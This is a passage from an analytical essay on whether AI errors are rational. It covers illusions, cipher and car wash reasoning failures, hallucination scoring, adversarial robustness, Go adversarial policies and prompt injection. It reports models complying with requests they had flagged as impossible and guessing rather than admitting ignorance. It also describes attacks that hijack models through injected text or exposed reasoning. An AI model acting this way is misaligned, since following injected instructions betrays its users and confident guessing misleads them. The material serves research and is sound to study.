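These percentages could mislead on their own, because a question such as "the lines are equal, but which looks longer?" prompts the model to name one, and a model might always name "top". Watanabe therefore drew reversed images, in which the elements that cause the illusion favour the other side. A model with a fixed preference would pick the illusion side half the time across the two versions. After being told the truth, Sonnet with thinking picked it in 85% of the answers that named a side, so its answers depended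 on the drawing. Haiku without thinking picked it close to half the time.

The models made a different mistake on the control images, which lack the elements that cause the illusion. In the Kanizsa figure, three notched discs make people see a triangle that isn't drawn. People stop seeing the triangle when the notches are turned outward, but the models still reported one in 90% to 100% of answers. They also described the still control images for two illusions of movement as moving or shimmering at least 94% of the time. The models seem to have recognised the general layout of these figures and given the answer that goes with it.

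There were almost no illusion answers to the factual question, but this is also weaker evidence of accurate vision than it seems. In a genuine illusion of size or length, the factual answer is always "the same", so a model could get it right by recalling that the figure is an illusion. Watanabe included real differences of 10% only in control images, where Sonnet detected them at least 99% of the time. The study did not test famous figures with a real difference in them, the combination on which GPT-5 failed.

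Watanabe concedes that the results cannot show whether the models perceive the illusions or have learned how people describe them. New drawings rule out memory of a particular image, and reversal rules out a fixed preference for one side. But a model could detect which way the arrowheads point in a Müller-Lyer figure and give the answer people usually give about which line is longer. Its answers would then change with the drawing as a person's do, even if it represented the lengths without distortion.

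If the question is how a figure looks to people, the illusion answer is correct, so 71% to 89% is not an error rate. Reporting a triangle when the notches face outward is an error, and it is hard to defend as a best guess because the direction of the notches is clearly visible.

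## When language models reason toward the expected answer

When a vision-language model counts four legs on a five-legged dog, it may have failed to detect the fifth leg. A similar failure is less likely with text, because a language model receives the exact words of a question, and in some tasks those words fully determine the answer. If the model instead gives the answer that is usually right for similar questions, it had enough evidence and must have used it incorrectly.

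### Why a text predictor prefers probable answers

Developers begin by training a language model to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argue that this origin still affects the model on tasks where probability shouldn't matter at all. By Bayes' rule, a model that seeks the most probable continuation of an input is seeking the output with the highest value of

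P(input | output) × P(output)

The second factor is a prior that favours common sentences over strange ones. When only one output fits the input, the first factor is zero for all the others, so the prior should have no influence. But a trained network is unlikely to have learned the first factor perfectly, and if it treats several outputs as possible, the prior influences which one it produces. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a system shaped by text prediction should behave as if it multiplied the two factors, not that models actually do so.

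One of their tests used rot-13, a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, so "owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja". When GPT-4 decoded a sentence about building "a bridge of their owl", it wrote "own" instead of "owl".

Suppose that "own" is 100,000 times more probable than "owl" at the end of that sentence. Someone who decodes every letter perfectly can ignore this, because "own" could never have produced "bjy". Now suppose the decoder gets one letter in 100 wrong, and each of the other 25 letters is equally likely to be the mistake. A decoded "l" is then about 2,500 times more likely if the true letter is "l" than if it is "n", so the prior still makes "own" about 40 times more probable than "owl". With one error in 10,000 letters, the factor of 2,500 rises to about 250,000, and "owl" becomes 2.5 times more probable than "own".

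"Own" can therefore be the best guess for a system that decodes unreliably. But the input is clear, and the noise comes from the system's calculation. People who misjudge the speed of a faint grating have no better measurements, whereas a language model can write out the alphabet and work letter by letter, or re-encode "own" and see that it doesn't match the cipher. The model can correct the error without more evidence, so the error isn't part of the price of a prior in the strict sense.

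### Ciphers and other tasks with one right answer

McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news service, replaced some words with unlikely ones to make less probable versions, then shuffled the words of those versions to make very improbable ones. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in 2023 on the original and shuffled sentences. The last task instead had single words as answers, either common or rare.

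| Task | Probable answer | Improbable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Put a reversed sentence back in order | 97% | 53% |
| Translate Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Form a word from the initials of other words | 76% | 67% |

GPT-4 could spell 99.9% of 1,000 test words, so ignorance of spelling doesn't explain the results. The direction of the errors also fits the theory. When the researchers put one odd word into an ordinary sentence and encoded the sentence, GPT-4 produced the usual word more often than the correct one. It changed "otters" to "others", and "beige" to "big" in "a very beige responsibility".

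When GPT-4 decoded text whose letters had been shifted by 10 places, its answers were on average 68 single-character edits from the correct text, compared with about 3 for rot-13, which is much more common online. Some of the shift-10 answers were famous quotations, including the start of Hamlet's soliloquy. A sound observer would also rely more on its prior as its decoding got worse, but it should say so if it had decoded almost nothing.

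Other errors in the same study have little to do with expected answers. GPT-4 sorted words correctly 80% of the time in alphabetical order but only 32% of the time in reverse. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. For numbers, where both orders are common, accuracy was 82% ascending and 80% descending. GPT-4 probably had less practice with the rare task, which made the calculation itself less reliable.

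In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of these tests on o1-preview, an OpenAI model from September 2024 that works through a problem in hidden text before it answers. Accuracy was much higher, but the pattern was the same. On shift ciphers, o1 scored 47% when the answer was least probable and 92% when it was most probable. It also generated more hidden text for improbable answers. Extra checking is desirable when a calculation conflicts with a strong expectation, but here it wasn't enough to eliminate the gap in accuracy.

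McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The hidden reasoning is generated text, so it may drift toward probable words at every step. Alternatively, the model may compare several lines of reasoning and favour the one that ends in a plausible answer. Favouring plausible answers would often be useful. People rarely encode shuffled sentences, so a decoded message that makes no sense usually contains a decoding mistake. The researchers note that similar corrections help when a model fixes typing errors. In their tests, though, the odd words were deliberate, as in a trick question.

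### Walking to the car wash

Much stronger models have since replaced the ones that produced these cipher scores. The car wash question gave newer models a harder test of the same kind, because walking is good advice for almost every other errand 50 metres away. In early 2026, Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* put the question to 53 models as a forced choice between "walk" and "drive". A companion post, *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*, gives the results. Eleven models chose "drive" on a single run, but only five did so on all ten repeats. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, and GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were never right. Of 10,000 people given the same choice, 71.5% said "drive". People evidently make this mistake too, although some of those who said "walk" may have clicked without reading.

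The models' explanations don't support blaming the question for their wrong answers. A defender of premise 3 could blame it because asking whether to walk or drive implies that either would work, so perhaps the car is already at the car wash. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) classified the wrong answers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. About 70% considered only the distance, and about 20% added justifications such as saving fuel. In the remaining 10%, the model acknowledged that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking.

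Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked. When the original question had come without other instructions, the model corrected itself in 95% of cases. The follow-up question reveals most of the answer, but a model without the relevant knowledge could not have used the hint so reliably.

### Requests that nobody could carry out

One question provides little evidence about reasoning in general, so Wu and colleagues built SaliTrap, a test of 1,145 requests that each contain a hidden impossibility. Some involve an unsuitable tool, such as a slotted spoon for carrying water, or an unsuitable place, such as using a lighter 50 metres under water. Others depend on changing the past, such as buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain, or on a substitute that breaks a rule, such as paying with a photograph of banknotes. Each request also contains numbers that could prompt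 a calculation.

A model passed if it identified the impossibility and declined to produce a plan. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, at 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%. Eight models scored below 30%. Models failed more often when requests contained more numbers.

Wu and colleagues selected these items because a model had failed them. A strong model attempted each draft, and if it caught the trap in a naturally worded one, a rewriting step made the trap harder to notice. The scores therefore don't measure how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, as the researchers point out. Every item is also impossible, so a model that habitually objects would score well even if its judgement were poor.

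Ordinary requests are nearly always feasible, so a model with a sound prior would expect a new request to be feasible too. That expectation might explain why a model overlooks a trap, but it can't explain why a model would point out the problem and then comply, as GLM-5.1 did in 44% of its answers. Once a model has established that a plan cannot work, the feasibility of typical requests is no longer a reason to go along with it. A learned tendency to do what the user asks seems a more likely cause.

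Wu and colleagues' evidence that knowledge returns when the task framing is removed comes only from answers in which four models had noticed the trap but complied. When asked about the impossible premise on its own, each model answered correctly more than 90% of the time. The models had already shown that they could spot the problem, so this result is less surprising than it sounds. DeepSeek-R1 noticed and complied in only 16% of its answers and failed in other ways in about 60%. The experiment doesn't show how often it had the necessary knowledge in those other failures.

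A similar gap appears when a model cannot have expectations about the subject. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tests models on puzzles about invented things such as a "Kitylu". Each puzzle gives general rules, then reveals facts one at a time and asks whether a conclusion still holds. Nearly all of the nine models handled facts that supported their previous answer better than facts that defeated it. Several correctly judged that a new fact weakened the conclusion but didn't change their answer. Sadhu and colleagues call this confirmation bias. But a supporting fact leaves the right answer unchanged, so a model that always repeated its previous answer would show the same gap. Either way, a model can stick to a conclusion against the evidence without any prior about the world.

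### The same instructions in two prompts

If the errors were the best guesses available, rewording the instructions without adding facts shouldn't help much. Jo tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, asking the car wash question 20 times under each set of instructions. The model never recommended driving when it had no instructions or was only asked to act as an expert adviser. Adding facts about the user, including that the car was parked in the driveway, raised its score to 30%. Asking it to state the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order, raised the score to 85% without any new facts.

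The "task" step seems to have determined whether the model answered correctly. The model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers, and as getting the person there in the three incorrect ones. Combining the structured prompt with all the extra information produced 20 correct answers out of 20.

In a second study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) gave the same ten-line structured prompt to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered correctly 100 times out of 100. When Jo placed the four-step instructions inside a commercial interview-coaching product's prompt, which was more than 60 lines long, the score fell to 0 out of 20 with one user profile and 6 out of 20 with another.

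Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which push the model to answer before it reasons. In a separate trial, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", worked out that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. Jo's explanation is plausible, but the two prompts differed in much more than the order of reasoning. The longer prompt also told the model to play a job candidate and keep its answers short. Both studies used a single question and one family of models, and the second ran with extended thinking off.

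Jo also didn't test a matched question to which "walk" is the right answer, such as one about buying a sponge at the car wash. Most of the prompts that seemed effective in Li and colleagues' tests failed on such a question. Jo's prompts may have improved the model's reasoning, or some of them may just have made "drive" a more likely answer. The statements of the task favour the first explanation, at least for Sonnet 4.5.

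### Belief and logic in people

People also let expectations influence conclusions they should reach by logic alone. Suppose no nutritional things are inexpensive, and some vitamin tablets are inexpensive. It follows that some vitamin tablets are not nutritional, but many people reject the argument because its conclusion sounds false. Psychologists call this belief bias. In a 1983 experiment, Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard measured how often people accepted four kinds of argument.

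| Argument | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid | 71% | 10% |

The bias may come from a useful rule that reasoning from true premises to a false conclusion must contain a mistake. Someone unsure of their own logic can sensibly use this rule to check it. The check fails for the vitamin tablets because the first premise is false, and valid reasoning from a false premise can lead to a false conclusion. As with the cipher, more reliable reasoning would correct the answer without anyone having to give up a true belief about vitamins.

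In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning* (2022), Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found that language models, like people, were more accurate on several kinds of logic problem when the correct answer agreed with common knowledge. This similarity doesn't establish a common cause, because the models learned from text that people wrote and may have picked up the pattern from human arguments.

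### When a bias saves effort

In *Resource-rational analysis* (2020), Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, who is also an author of both cipher studies, offer a different defence of human error. They judge a way of thinking by weighing its expected benefit against the time and effort it takes. A thinker can therefore be right to stop at a wrong answer, even if more thought could have corrected it.

Their work on anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay too close to a starting number, shows the logic. Suppose a first guess is off by 20, each further step of thought halves the error, and the goal is to minimize the remaining error plus a penalty for each step. If the penalty is 1 per step, it is best to stop after four steps, with an error of 1.25. If the penalty is 3, it is best to stop after two, with an error of 5. The estimate remains biased toward the starting number in both cases.

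This weakens premise 3 to the claim that the models' errors are the best use of limited computation, rather than the best reading of the evidence. Much as with convenient priors, critics object that a researcher who can freely choose the penalties for using computation can make almost any bias look efficient. Iris van Rooij and colleagues point out that finding the best shortcut may be as computationally hard as solving the original problem. Dobromir Rahnev, who also questioned claims of optimal perception, accepts the approach as a research method but warns against concluding from it that people really are resource-rational.

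For language models, we can at least measure some of the resources used, such as time. In Jo's first study, the median answer took 4.6 seconds with no instructions, 7.9 seconds with the structured prompt, and 7.6 seconds with a prompt that only asked for expert advice. Although the last two took almost the same time, the structured prompt scored 85% and the expert-advice prompt 0%, so the model was using its time poorly there. Response time is only a rough measure of computation, but it's hard to see the original error as an efficient compromise.

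More thinking can also weaken a useful expectation. Someone who says that some students passed usually means that not all of them did, although the sentence would be literally true if they all had. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied how long models thought before choosing between the everyday reading and the literal one. In 30 of 40 open models, full-length thinking produced fewer everyday readings of "some" or "or". GPT-5 chose the everyday reading of "some" about 21 percentage points less often at high reasoning effort than at minimal effort.

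The change wasn't steady as the thinking limit rose. With a limit of 128 tokens (short pieces of text), the open model Qwen3-8B chose the everyday reading of "some" 37 points more often than with no thinking. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it did so 22 points less often. Kou and colleagues infer that models typically adopt the everyday reading early and then drop it when they check the literal meaning. Thinking also improved Qwen3-8B's understanding of figurative language, and it made DeepSeek-V4 choose the everyday reading of "some" more often. Longer thinking therefore doesn't simply replace the expected answer with the true one. The literal reading is correct in a logic exam but can be a misunderstanding in conversation.

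### Facts that appear only once

In the cipher and car wash tasks, the model had the information it needed to answer correctly. Models also make some false statements because they lack the necessary fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) shows that a model trained only to predict text will produce plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations, even if all its training data is true.

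Their proof compares writing with a simpler task, which is telling valid statements from errors. Take a mixture in which half the statements come from the training distribution and half are errors chosen at random. Let |V| be the number of possible valid statements and |E| the number of possible errors. Classify a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Then

model's error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

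Here δ measures miscalibration, the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their true total probability. Training on text prediction pushes δ toward zero, because a model with nonzero δ could predict better just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

For example, a model may have to name the birthday of a person whose birthday appears nowhere in the data, and give all 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the classifier rejects them all, including the right one. The right date makes up half of the mixture, so the classifier is wrong about half of it. No date passes the threshold, so δ is 0, and the bound is 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, which is almost exactly how often the model's guess will be wrong.

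Kalai and colleagues use an idea from Alan Turing to estimate how many such facts a model will face. The share of items that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a model straight from this training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts a correction for sample size, and it covers only facts that are random and unrelated to one another. In this example, the minimum error rate it guarantees is only about 8% with a million training examples, rising to about 18% with 100 million.

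The argument doesn't cover every error models make. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which presents an earlier version, found no statistical reason for errors about facts that tend to appear more than once in the training data, or about systematic matters such as arithmetic. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts letters reliably. Kalai and colleagues attribute V3's failure to a poor fit to the task, and the theorem doesn't imply that such errors must remain.

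A model that has to name a date for a birthday it doesn't know can only invent one. Its good prior isn't to blame, because an observer with the same evidence and no prior would do no better. The model could also decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it used only a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and otherwise said "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* likewise rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. Such a model would be a poor predictor of text, with a large δ, but most users want an assistant rather than a predictor. Premise 4 may therefore hold for a pure text predictor but fail for the products companies build from one.

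Later training reduces hallucinations without eliminating them, and the usual way of scoring models may be partly responsible for those that remain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, note that most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so even a wild guess has a better expected score than admitting ignorance. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, OpenAI's o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, but it got more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

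A penalty for wrong answers reduces the incentive to guess. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and declining earns nothing, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). That is 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues put SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with equivalent scoring rules stated in each question. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but at both of these penalties all four scored below zero, worse than if they had declined every question. Fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were therefore correct at the lower penalty, and fewer than 90% at the higher one. A model with the same knowledge but an accurate estimate of its own uncertainty would have guessed less often.

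## What it costs to remove the errors

Premise 4 is that nobody can remove the models' errors without losing more than they gain. To make a model more robust, developers can give up accuracy on ordinary inputs or use more training data, a larger model or more computation per answer. Only the lost accuracy could be a tradeoff that comes with a prior, because data and computing power cost money but don't force anyone to accept new mistakes. An apparent fix may also just replace some errors with others. Telling GPT-5 to ignore prior knowledge did this on famous illusions, and structured prompts may have done it on the car wash question.

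### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training is the standard defence for image classifiers. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training first lets an imaginary attacker make each image as difficult as possible:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [the maximum over δ of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y)]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and δ is any change within a stated limit. This is a minimax problem because the developer minimises a loss that the attacker maximises.

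Nobody can find an attacker's best move against a deep network exactly, so developers approximate it. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual recipe for CIFAR-10. The program starts with a small random change to the image. It then takes ten steps, each time moving every pixel value by 2 levels out of 255 in the direction that raises the loss and trimming the total change to each value to at most 8 levels. Finally, it adjusts the weights using the altered image and the original label. Because of the ten extra steps, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation.

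The effect of adversarial training can be seen in a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker can change each value by up to ε, the worst change lowers the correct label's score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With ε = 0.03, a classifier with a weight of 1 on a single feature loses 0.03, while one with a weight of 0.1 on each of 100 features loses 0.3. Adversarial training therefore discourages a model from adding up many weak patterns. This lowers clean accuracy only if the patterns carry information the model can't get elsewhere, as in the data for which Tsipras and colleagues proved their theorem.

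### What robust classifiers give up

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests defended classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. It does not list standard models for comparison, but *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) added them for all 186 robust models in four of RobustBench's tests. The table shows the most robust model in each test as of July 2026, beside the standard model with the highest clean accuracy. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

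| Images and largest change allowed | Clean accuracy, most robust model | Robust accuracy, same model | Clean accuracy, best standard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels per pixel value | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8 levels per pixel value | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4 levels per pixel value | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

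Standard models usually fail completely under these attacks. Salvatore and colleagues measured one with 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% robust accuracy.

The choice between a standard and a robust model depends on how often attacks occur. If the best standard model on CIFAR-10 gets every attacked image wrong, the robust model makes fewer errors overall once more than about 7% of images are attacked. On ImageNet the figure is about 16%. The standard model is clearly the better choice for a photo album, but probably not for a content filter that people are trying to evade.

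These gaps overstate the accuracy lost to robustness itself, because the best standard models differ from the robust ones in other ways. CoCa, which holds the ImageNet record, is a very large model that also learned from billions of other images. When Bunzel compared robust models with standard models of the same architecture, the average loss of clean accuracy ranged from 4 points in the easier CIFAR-10 test to 14 on CIFAR-100, and was 8.5 on ImageNet. One robust ImageNet model was 0.39 points more accurate than its standard counterpart, though the counterpart used an older training recipe.

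The loss in clean accuracy has also shrunk. On ImageNet, the average robust model published in 2020 had a clean accuracy of 60.3%, about 30 points below the best standard model of the time. For models published in 2024, the gap was about 14 points. Newer robust models use better architectures, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of robustness on accuracy. But much of the loss that seemed necessary in 2020 evidently came from poor engineering.

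### How far scale can go

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether larger models and more data would close the rest of the gap on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million computer-generated images, and fitted the loss under attack with a formula of the kind developers use for language models:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink toward zero as the model and dataset grow, leaving E, the loss that scaling can't remove. The researchers also let B and E depend on how realistic the generated images were.

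According to the formula, the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network less than a third of its size, trained with the same amount of compute, was about one point more robust. With more compute, the researchers raised the record from about 71% to 73.71%, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%.

The long-range forecast was much less encouraging. Even with unlimited images of perfect quality, robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Getting there would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024. The record-setting model had needed a little over 10^21, so the forecast stretches the curve about a billionfold beyond anything the researchers trained, and I would not put much weight on the exact height of the plateau. (The costs also apply only to the training methods of the time.)

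To find out why there might be a plateau, the team looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled its best model. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 labelled each one. The researchers got about 64% right on average, and GPT-4 got 44%. If people had also labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

Some of the images no longer showed their original class. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of four labellers identified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, the model and most labellers gave the same wrong answer, which suggests that the attack had turned them into recognisable pictures of something else. Others showed nothing clear. Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy rises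 to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

The 96% figure comes from only three members of the research team, and the attacks targeted the network rather than people, so it doesn't measure how well human vision resists attack. Still, people correctly identify most of the valid images that the network gets wrong, so the pixels contain enough evidence for the correct answer.

### Gains since 2024

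The top model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard adds one step to an adversarially trained network. The method, *MeanSparse* (2024), blocks small variations of each internal feature around its average value, on the theory that attackers exploit these variations while ordinary recognition hardly depends on them. Compared with the record-setting model from the scaling study, its robust accuracy is about 1.6 points higher and its clean accuracy less than 0.1 points lower. Premise 4 implies that robustness should not improve with so little loss of clean accuracy, though the gain here is small.

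*Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) reduces the conflict between clean and robust accuracy by training one copy of a network on ordinary images and another on attacked ones. The method regularly averages the two copies' weights and restarts both from the average. *Generalist++* reports a better balance between clean and robust accuracy than methods that train a single network on both goals at once.

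*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that reached 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. Its units behave like coupled oscillators, so that neighbouring units pull one another toward agreement, and it first learns to predict one altered view of an image from another. The oscillators alone gave 64.98%, while the same preliminary training gave an ordinary network almost no robustness. The score isn't comparable with those on the leaderboard, because the network starts from a random state each time and needs a different version of the attack. The trade-off between accuracy and robustness also remains, since the network's clean accuracy is lower than that of large adversarially trained models, and one change to the oscillators raised clean accuracy but sharply reduced robustness. Still, a change of inductive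 bias provided most of the robustness that developers previously got by training on attacked images.

### The cost in data

Ranade and Sahai's linear model became accurate well before it became robust, and a classifier can do the same. Suppose each image has 10,000 pixel values and belongs to one of two classes. The average image in one class is a fixed pattern of +1s and −1s, and the average image in the other is the same pattern with the signs flipped. Each pixel also has noise with a standard deviation of 5, so no single pixel reliably indicates the class.

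A learner can use one labelled example as a template. It multiplies each pixel of a new image by the matching pixel in the template, adds up the products, and picks the class by the sign of the total. For a new image from the template's class, the total averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the learner is almost never wrong.

An attacker who changes each pixel value by 0.25, a twentieth of the noise, can lower the total by about 10,200, because the template is mostly noise and the attacker can push every pixel against it. The learner then mislabels about half of all new images. If the learner averages 100 examples instead, most of the noise in the template cancels out. The same attack lowers the total by only about 2,500, and the learner rarely mislabels an image.

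Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that every learning method needs these extra examples. In their version of the problem, with d pixel values, one training example is enough for 99% clean accuracy, but robustness against a change of fixed size takes a number of examples that grows roughly as √d. The best rule for these data uses the true pattern as its template, and it is both more accurate and more robust than the fragile rule learned from one example.

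The same work contains an exception, in which every pixel is either fully black or fully white. A learner can then round each pixel of an attacked image to the nearer of the two, which erases any small change. With rounding, one example is enough for robustness too, whereas a learner restricted to linear rules still needs many more. Images of handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and adding the rounding step to a network greatly reduced the number of training images it needed to become robust. In this case, a better inductive bias replaces the extra data without reducing accuracy.

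Photographs have no such shortcut. The CIFAR-10 network that Schmidt and colleagues trained scored 47% on attacked test images, about 50 points below its score on attacked training images. The gap is a sign that the network had too few training examples, and it helps explain why later record-setting networks were trained on hundreds of millions of generated images.

### The cost in model size

Robustness may also require a larger model. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider a model with p parameters that fits n training examples, each a list of d numbers. Let L be the model's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of distance between two inputs. A robust model needs a small L. Their law states that if the labels contain some noise and the model fits them more closely than the noise allows, then

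L ≥ c × √(n × d / p)

where c depends on how closely the model fits the noise. The formula leaves out logarithmic factors.

The proof relies on the fact that, in high dimensions, a function that changes slowly has almost the same value on nearly all inputs. Such a function is very unlikely to match a long list of noisy labels, and any one function's chance of matching all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can produce roughly e^p noticeably different functions. For one of them to fit, p must be at least about nd/L², and rearranging this gives the law.

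MNIST has 60,000 images of 784 pixels each, so n × d is about 47 million. A network with 60,000 parameters can memorise the labels, but if we ignore c, its L must be at least 28. The minimum falls to 10 with 470,000 parameters and to 1 with 47 million.

Bubeck and Sellke also compared the law with real networks, in a discussion they call "highly speculative". Images of digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways, so they replaced d with an estimate between 15 and 150. The law then requires 1 million to 10 million parameters. In earlier experiments, robust accuracy on digits had jumped from 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. For ImageNet, the same reasoning suggests 10 billion to 100 billion parameters, far more than the robust networks of 2021 had.

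Shmalo's *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) has since proved the original conjecture behind the law, up to one logarithmic factor. Peter's *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) extended the law to data with more extreme values than the first proof allowed. Neither result implies that a large model will be robust. Peter cites work on one simple type of network that stays fragile at every size, and Richardson and Weiss's wider and deeper networks were no more robust than their small ones.

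The law also does not directly concern new inputs. It applies to models that fit noisy training labels, so it does not apply if a developer stops training before the model starts fitting the noise. Bubeck and Sellke left the connection to robustness on new data as an open problem. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) makes that connection for classification, and finds that a classifier also needs on the order of n × d parameters to fit its training data with stable answers. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) starts from the difference between robust error on training data and on new data, and makes no special assumptions about how the data are distributed. The minimum it derives for L grows only as n^(1/d) and does not include the number of parameters. For the digits, n^(1/d) is about 1.01, so this general result constrains very little. For models with small errors, the minimum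 also depends on the size of the attack, but still not directly on p. It is therefore unsettled how much robustness on new data depends on model size.

### The cost in computation per answer

A model can also think longer about each answer without changing its weights or whatever expectations they contain. Wojciech Zaremba, who co-wrote the original 2013 report on adversarial examples, and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They gave the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini different amounts of time to think while attackers tried to mislead them. In many tasks, the share of successful attacks fell toward zero as thinking time grew, although the researchers had not trained the models against those attacks. If the errors had been the best answers available from the evidence, more thought about the same evidence should not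 have removed them.

Extra thinking did not reliably help, however, when the rules the model was supposed to follow were open to interpretation, and some attacks worked by making a model think too little or think unproductively.

Tong Wu and colleagues found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) that smaller open models also became more robust with longer reasoning, but only as long as the attacker could not see or exploit the reasoning. Once the intermediate steps were exposed, longer reasoning made the models less robust. This can happen because each extra step is another chance for something the attacker wants to appear. If that chance is 0.1% per step, the chance that it appears at least once is about 10% after 100 steps and 63% after 1,000.

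### Superhuman programs that lose at Go

These failures can persist even in highly capable models, such as the programs that have for years played the board game Go far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, one of the strongest programs. Human amateurs could easily beat this opponent, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won by steering games into an unusual kind of position that KataGo misjudged. Human experts learned to use the same strategy against several leading programs without a computer's help.

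Such positions almost never occur in normal play, so a program that ignores them loses very little on average. A defender of premise 3 could point to this, and it explains why training never corrected the mistake. But the mistake is not a best guess from weak evidence, because both players in Go see the whole board and amateurs handle these positions correctly.

Fixing it has still been hard. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tried three defences: training on examples of the problem positions, repeated rounds of training against new opponents, and a different network architecture. Some of the defended programs resisted the strategies already known, but none withstood an opponent newly trained against it. Most of the new winning strategies were variations on the old one. A person who understands the trick can usually recognise its variants, but the programs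 seem to have learned the specific examples without the general idea behind them.

The Go results therefore count against premise 4 if it is read as a claim about what is possible, because playing well does not require the blunder. They also give reason to doubt that greater capability will remove such errors by itself.

### Instructions hidden in what a model reads

Prompt injection means placing instructions in material that a model reads for a user, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows them instead of the user's. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that developers may never fully eliminate the problem. In December 2025, writing about the security of its Atlas browser, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering and said it was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

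The NCSC's reason concerns how language models process input and has little to do with priors. In older software, a programmer can mark one part of a message as a command and another as data, and the computer will never execute the data. A language model receives everything as a single stream of text and predicts what comes next. Nothing in its design enforces a boundary between the user's request and the other text in that stream.

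A model sensibly learns that text phrased as a request usually deserves a response. But whether it does also depends on who wrote the text, and the software around the model normally has this information. The weakness arises because the system's design doesn't keep that information attached to the text, so fixing this weakness would not require the model to give up any accurate belief about the world.

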